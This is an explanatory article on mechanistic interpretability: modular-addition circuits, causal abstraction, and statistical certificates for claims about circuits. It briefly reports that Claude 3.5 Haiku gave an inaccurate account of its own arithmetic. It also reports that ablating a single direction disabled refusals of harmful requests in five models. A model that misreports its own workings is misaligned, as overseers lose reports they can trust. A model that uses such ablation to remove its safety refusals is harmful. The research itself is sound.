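Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, and 0 for 10 and 4. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

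Zhong and colleagues compared the two networks using features on which the algorithms differ.

| Test | Network A | Network B | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of slightly changing a and slightly changing b | 99% | 33% | Averaging treats the two inputs alike, while the products in the Clock algorithm generally don't |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between a and b (from 0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 | The score depends on the gap in the Pizza algorithm but not in the Clock |

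When the researchers restricted network A to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed on particular gaps between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a fair approximation.

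### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed the conclusion that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one more abstract method. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

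A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers close to the answer on one of the circles, and the answer is the number that the groups have in common. The team found that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as this account predicts. They compared the two algorithms to two programs that follow the same search strategy but store their data differently.

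This is partly a disagreement about levels of description. Two networks can follow the same general strategy even if one adds angles and the other averages points. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in practice. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds from Zhong and colleagues and examined the signals that reach the neurons. In both, the kind of flat disc that averaging produces accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within the group of neurons they examined. They found a similar pattern in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

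This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But it mostly shows what the signals contain, and the network could still use the remaining variation of less than 1 per cent. Anyone making the claim also has to explain why network B's scores depended so much less on the gap between a and b. One test would be to remove everything outside the disc and see whether network B's scores still depend less on that gap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that their methods apply only to modular addition.

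Networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. Ordinary training concentrated the calculation in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When the researchers made the learning signals equally strong for every neuron, the figure rose to about 254. The networks still used the same kind of circular calculation, and accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The more spread-out networks were less affected when the researchers deleted neurons at random, so networks that use the same algorithm can respond differently to such damage.

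Goodfire found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circles for both sums and dates. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a circuit this general could justify more trust than one tied to particular content. To justify that trust, researchers need evidence about how the circuit's parts work together across tasks, not just on one sum.

### What "Copying Before Suppression" claims

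Dahiya and Blondin mainly asked why the Pythia models prefer the wrong name for a period early in training. At its worst point, the model with 160 million parameters chose correctly in only 32 per cent of the sentences, even though it was getting better at predicting ordinary text. In their explanation, the model copies the wrong name from the prompt, rather than reciting training data, because the heads that copy the repeated name are already active while the head that later suppresses it has barely developed.

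They support the parts of this explanation with different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A set of heads favours the repeated name | Replacing their output with an average from sentences without a repeated name improves the correct name's position | Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a separately trained 160-million model |
| These heads carry the name's identity | Changing the name they read changes the name they favour | The same four |
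| Missing suppression contributes to the error | Giving the early model the suppressing head's final parameters closes 35 to 68 per cent of the gap to its final performance | The three official Pythia models |
| Related reversals occur elsewhere | Some interventions help early in training and do harm later | Larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B |

The transplanted parameters are strong evidence that the suppressing head can correct much of the error, because nothing else in the early model changed. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that the head is the only cause of the recovery. The evidence about the copying heads is somewhat weaker. Replacing their output improved the correct name's position relative to the repeated name in all four models. On a stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated name, the improvement was clear in only two models.

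The researchers also don't claim that the other models use the same heads or mechanism. They don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They note that their models are fairly small and their tasks highly structured, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

### Whether a model's own account counts

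A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be wrong, though asking for one is much easier than examining the model's activity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues had traced a different method. The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have been a step in producing that answer.

One such case shows that a model's account can be wrong, not that it always is. A self-report is evidence about a mechanism to the extent that the report would change if the mechanism did. Researchers could test this by, for example, weakening the pathway that produces the rough total and asking the model again how it got its answer. They should compare cases in which the written answer stays the same, because otherwise the model could infer from a wrong answer that something had changed. They also need a control in which they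 disturb an unrelated part of the model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model reports a change in 30 per cent of the cases where researchers weaken the pathway and in 2 per cent of the control cases. A report of a change would then be 15 times as likely if the pathway had been weakened as if it hadn't. The absence of a report would be only 1.4 times as likely in a control case (98 per cent against 70 per cent). The model's self-reports could therefore be quite good evidence of a change but poor evidence that nothing had changed.

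Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because the model reads that text when it produces the answer. The text can therefore be part of the mechanism, though it may not be. Researchers can test this by editing the text. For example, if a model has written that 6 + 9 makes 15 and that it will carry the 1, they can change this to carrying nothing and let the model continue. An answer of 85 would suggest that the model used the edited step, while 95 would suggest that it either didn't use it or corrected the mistake.

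## How much a finite experiment can establish about mechanism

Even with full access to a model's internal activity, researchers may not be able to tell how the model works. Internal data can fit several mechanisms, just as a list of correct sums fits all three adders, and researchers can try only some of the possible inputs and interventions.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

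Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of evidence pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

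The network was small enough for the team to try every part of it. They found 85 parts that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then found an average of about 536 ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates, or more than 45,000 altogether. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions always had the effect that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test, and the team counted 159 ways to fit them onto the network.

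One neuron can be read as computing different functions, because someone has to decide which levels of activity count as "on". Take a neuron that adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as on, and "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

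These counts make the disagreement look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Several overlapping parts of a network can also each be enough to compute XOR, which is a contradiction only if someone claims that one of them is the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

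One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This is a good reply for an engineer who wants to steer a model. It is less helpful to someone who claims that a model computed an answer instead of retrieving it, because that claim is about which of two mechanisms the model used.

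### When the translation does the work

Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by using causal abstraction, which checks whether interchange interventions change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. A variable in the algorithm, such as a carried digit, is rarely located in a single neuron, so a program searches for an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's activity into new coordinates. In an interchange intervention, researchers replace one of these coordinates with its value for another input, translate the result back and let the network continue.

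*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a map that can be any reversible function can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. Passing this test with such a map therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity and that every layer has some activity that leads to each possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can itself identify the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer and select activity that makes the network give that answer.

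This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a complex map, they matched a simple algorithm to the models at up to 100 per cent accuracy, even when the models' parameters were still random and the models couldn't do the task.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, these maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task through training. But this restriction assumes that models store information in a simple form, and there is evidence that they don't always.

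Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. The complex map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend causal abstraction and argue that researchers should approach the choice of maps through generalisation and prediction. They point out that philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to define when a physical system carries out a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system and the computation, and "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too weak.

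Even a rotation can mislead, as *Parasite Features* shows with an imaginary model. The model has a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything else. Suppose its activity is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman. A separate signal makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. A rotation can combine the two into their sum, which is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter". Swapping the woman's sum into the man's sentence raises it by 4, and the intervention splits this increase equally between the gender neuron and the verb signal. The verb signal therefore rises from −1 to +1, and the model writes "are" when it should write "is". This result wrongly suggests that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

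The paper reports such features in trained models, for both grammar and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

### The distance to the nearest rival

He and colleagues study how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism, and whether any number would be enough. The answer depends on the claim's nearest rival. Of all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, this is the one whose results are hardest to distinguish from those of the actual mechanism. The information distance, D*, is the average amount of evidence that one trial provides against the nearest rival if researchers choose the best mix of trials. Evidence here means the natural logarithm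 of the likelihood ratio, so the evidence from independent trials adds up. In symbols,

D*(θ) = max over w of { min over θ′ of [ sum over a of w_a × KL(P_a,θ ‖ P_a,θ′) ] }

Here θ is the actual mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, and w_a is the share of trials that use experiment a. P_a,θ is the probability distribution of that experiment's results under θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when θ is true.

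A certificate is a rule for asserting a claim that has a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false. If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough, because a certificate would be no more likely to assert the claim than if it were false. Otherwise, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. At an error rate of 5 per cent, log(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so a claim with D* = 0.1 needs at least 30 trials on average. At 1 per cent it needs at least 46.

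Suppose researchers claim that swapping the activity of two attention heads changes a model's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. In fact it always does. The nearest rival is a model in which the swap works exactly 90 per cent of the time. Each success is 1/0.9 times as probable under the truth as under this rival, so 28 successes in a row give a likelihood ratio of 19 and 29 give a ratio of 21. A ratio of 20 is needed at the 5 per cent level. The lower the true success rate, the harder the claim is to establish:

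| How often the swap really works | D* for the claim "more than 90%" | Interventions needed on average, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | 29 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
| 92.5% | 0.0038 | 800 |
| 91.25% | 0.0009 | 3,300 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

From the second row to the fourth, each halving of the gap above 90 per cent roughly quadruples the number of interventions.

In real experiments, researchers don't know the true success rate. He and colleagues therefore calculate how probable the results are under a fixed mixture of possible mechanisms, and divide this by their probability under whichever falsifying mechanism fits them best. Researchers can assert the claim once the ratio reaches 1/α. If the claim is false, the chance that the ratio ever gets that high is at most α, so they can check after every trial and stop when they like. Checking an ordinary significance test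 after every trial would produce too many false positives.

### Identical behaviour and missing recordings

He and colleagues constructed two networks for which D* is exactly zero if an experimenter sees only the networks' behaviour. One has four units, each of which fires if an odd number of the other three are on. After two updates, the effects of units 2, 3 and 4 cancel out, so the state of unit 1 depends only on its own starting state. The units make mistakes 15 to 22 per cent of the time, so unit 1 returns to its starting state only about 58 per cent of the time.

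The other network is a chain. Unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is right 69.7 per cent of the time. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², again about 58 per cent.

The two networks differ in integrated information, or φ, which is roughly the causal power a system would lose if someone cut it apart in the least damaging way. φ is 0.28 bits in the first network and zero in the chain. One disputed theory identifies φ with consciousness, but he and his colleagues chose it as a hard case for measurement, so their argument doesn't depend on the theory. No number of trials would let someone establish that φ is above zero if they only set the input and read the output two updates later. Recording one suitable internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units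 gives the same odds in about four trials.

This is the same difficulty as with Block's lookup machine, but both networks here are tiny, so a limit on storage can't rule out either one. The equality holds only for the chosen delay. He and colleagues note that every tie of this kind they constructed breaks under another recording or intervention.

Access to a network's internals may not help if it is incomplete. In one four-unit network with a single unit unrecorded, the same data were compatible with values of φ as far apart as 0 and 1.13 bits. However many trials were run, a valid 95 per cent interval would have to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, and φ can't exceed 1.21 bits in a network of that size.

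When two units in a larger network went unrecorded, the data depended only on the product of their fidelities. A unit's fidelity is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore produce the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. A single intervention on one of the unrecorded units is enough to tell these cases apart.

### Cliffs

Some claims take a lot of testing to establish even when they are true by a wide margin. To see why, suppose a shopper picks the packet of rice with the lowest price per kilogram and reports its total price. If a 1 kg packet costs £2.00 and a 5 kg packet costs £10.01, the shopper reports £2.00. If the larger packet's price drops by 2p, the shopper reports £9.99.

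φ has a similar definition. The method selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection, but reports the total damage. A tiny change in the network can therefore make φ jump, which He and colleagues call a cliff. In one network, φ was 1.13 bits, but an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability reduced it to 0.33.

For networks on the high side of another cliff, φ was always at least 0.38 bits above the claimed minimum of 0.5, but a rival with φ below 0.273 lay just over the edge. The information distance to that rival was 0.594h², where h is the network's distance from the edge. At the 5 per cent level, a certificate therefore needs an average of at least 3,150 trials when h = 0.04, and 12,600 when h is half that. The certificates that He and colleagues simulated took 8 to 14 times as many trials as these minimums.

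A small change in success rate can also change the size of a circuit. Suppose researchers define size as the number of heads in the smallest set whose swap works more than 90 per cent of the time. If the best pair's success rate falls from 90.1 to 89.9 per cent, the circuit grows from two heads to at least three. Certifying that the pair's original rate of 90.1 per cent was above the threshold would take more than half a million interventions.

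### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to process a string of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The team then transplanted the activity of some units from a network's run on one string into its run on another. The smallest set of units whose transplant transferred the answer more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

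They also compared five language models that had the same design as GPT-2 small and were trained the same way except for the random seed. The seed determines chance events such as the starting parameters. The task was again to complete sentences about people such as Mary and John. The researchers replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from a sentence with a different repeated name, and checked whether the model switched to the answer for that sentence. At a threshold of 90 per cent, exactly one pair of heads was enough in each of the five models, while OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads. At 95 per cent, some of the five models needed two heads and others three.

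So equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal circuits. But a difference in circuit size may matter less than it seems to. In one of the five models, the circuit size at the 95 per cent threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97 and 99 per cent. The size changed because the best pair's success rate crossed the threshold twice, which doesn't mean that the model changed its method twice.

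Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with the threshold. He et al. found that with 100 prompts, this procedure produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. Chance alone explains such a figure, because a circuit that works 89.5 per cent of the time will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts in about 39 per cent of batches. With 2,000 prompts, the procedure still produced such false claims 16 per cent of the time, whereas the certificates produced none in 3,600 audits.

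### Auditing larger models

For larger models, researchers can't try every set of heads, so He and colleagues had to search for promising ones. They studied seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Besides the sentences about names, the tasks were recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they:

1. searched for small sets of heads that seemed to carry the answer;
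2. estimated the success rates in a pilot;
3. recorded the claims they would test and a predicted range for the number of interventions each would need;
4. ran the certificates on newly drawn prompts;
5. checked each certified set on a further sample.

Of the 223 claims audited, 220 were certified, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Every certified set also passed the final check. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. The ranges were meant to cover 80 per cent, so they were slightly wider than necessary.

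The first figure doesn't estimate the success rate for claims about language models in general, because the team registered only claims that the pilot already supported and ran only certificates that it expected to have the resources to complete. A certificate can prove a claim but can't disprove it, so the three failures don't show that those claims were false. The accurate predictions of resource use are more impressive, because the team made them before the tests and many could have been wrong.

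Three models from one family all recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. The circuit had three heads in the smallest and largest models and two in the middle one.

The team also audited a safety mechanism. In five models, they certified that removing a single direction from the model's internal activity stopped refusals of more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. This took only 120 to 200 trials per model. The models refused 65 to 91 per cent of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4 per cent after it. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. The result is strong evidence that refusal depends on that direction, but it doesn't show what the direction represents or how the model decides that a request is harmful.

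### What a certificate leaves open

The work is a recent preprint and has not yet passed peer review. Even if all its proofs are correct, each certificate applies only to particular components, a particular threshold, one kind of intervention and the kind of prompt that the researchers sampled. The sentences for the GPT-2 models, for example, came from 12 templates and 149 names.

A certificate controls the risk that a result is due to luck, but not the risk that researchers misinterpret it. Sutter and colleagues' complex maps could qualify for a certificate on a network with random parameters, because interventions using those maps do succeed on prompts with familiar names. This problem mostly didn't affect the work of He and colleagues, because they swapped whole heads, which needs no learned map. They say their method also works for learned directions and other features, but the choice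 of map would matter again in those cases.

Evidence that two heads carry the answer is also not enough to show that the model reasons. The researchers swapped the heads' outputs only at the last word. By then, earlier parts of the model may have already found the right name, leaving these heads only to pass it on. The two heads could play the same part whether the model had worked out the answer or memorised it.

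To certify that a model reasons, someone would first have to turn the claim into something measurable. For example, they could claim that when a model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", replacing its internal activity for one state with that for another makes it name the second state's capital more than 90 per cent of the time. That claim could be certified, but only for that kind of question, and the test would need controls for spurious pathways.

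### Reporting the explanations that remain

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that researchers should say when their evidence is consistent with several mechanisms. The paper is about scientists who use AI to find mechanisms in the world, such as the causes of a disease, but the argument applies equally well to mechanisms inside a model.

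His main example is Gregor Mendel's peas. In the second generation of one cross, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas occur in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this ratio, but so does a rival theory in which one weighted coin flip determines each pea's shape and another its colour, each with a three-quarters chance of the more common trait. McCormick's simulation included 6,000 such peas, but even six million couldn't distinguish the two theories, because D* is zero.

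A different cross can distinguish Mendel's rules from the coins. If the first-generation plants are bred with wrinkled green ones, Mendel's rules predict equal numbers of all four types, but the coins still give 9:3:3:1. Each pea provides 0.29 units of evidence against the coins on average, so about 11 peas could be enough to reject them at the 5 per cent level.

McCormick wants every claim about a mechanism to come with a "mechanism card". The card should state the assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what the evidence establishes under those assumptions, and what it leaves open. It should also name at least one result that would refute the claim. If several mechanisms remain, the authors should describe them and say which conclusions hold for all of them. For a circuit in one of the GPT-2 models, a card might look like this:

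| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Swapping the outputs of two heads at the last word switches the model's answer more than 90% of the time |
| Assumptions | The prompts come from the stated templates and names, and the swap replaces each head's whole output |
| Excluded | A success rate of 90% or less, with a 5% risk of error |
| Still possible | The heads work out which name is right, or they deliver a name that earlier layers have chosen |
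| Next test | Change only the earlier signal that marks a name as repeated, and see whether the heads switch to the other name |
| Would refute the claim | A success rate clearly below 90% on new prompts of the same kind |

Useful science often proceeds on partial evidence. Doctors, for instance, can use a treatment that works before anyone knows how it works. McCormick agrees that partial evidence can rule out explanations, guide further research and justify provisional action. He asks for the full standard only when someone claims to have discovered a general mechanism that will hold up under interventions, and even then they can meet it by reporting the alternatives that remain. This is a fair answer to the objection that his standard is too strict, because admitting that two explanations fit the data is much easier than deciding between them.

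McCormick argues that choosing the simplest explanation adds an assumption, so authors should still report the other explanations that fit without that assumption. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

Listing 45,000 explanations on a card would be impossible, but it is unnecessary because McCormick accepts that two mechanisms count as equivalent if they imply the same answer to the question being asked. Someone who wants to know whether a model carries a digit when it adds can treat explanations that differ only in where the carry is stored as one. They only have to report separately the mechanisms that don't carry.
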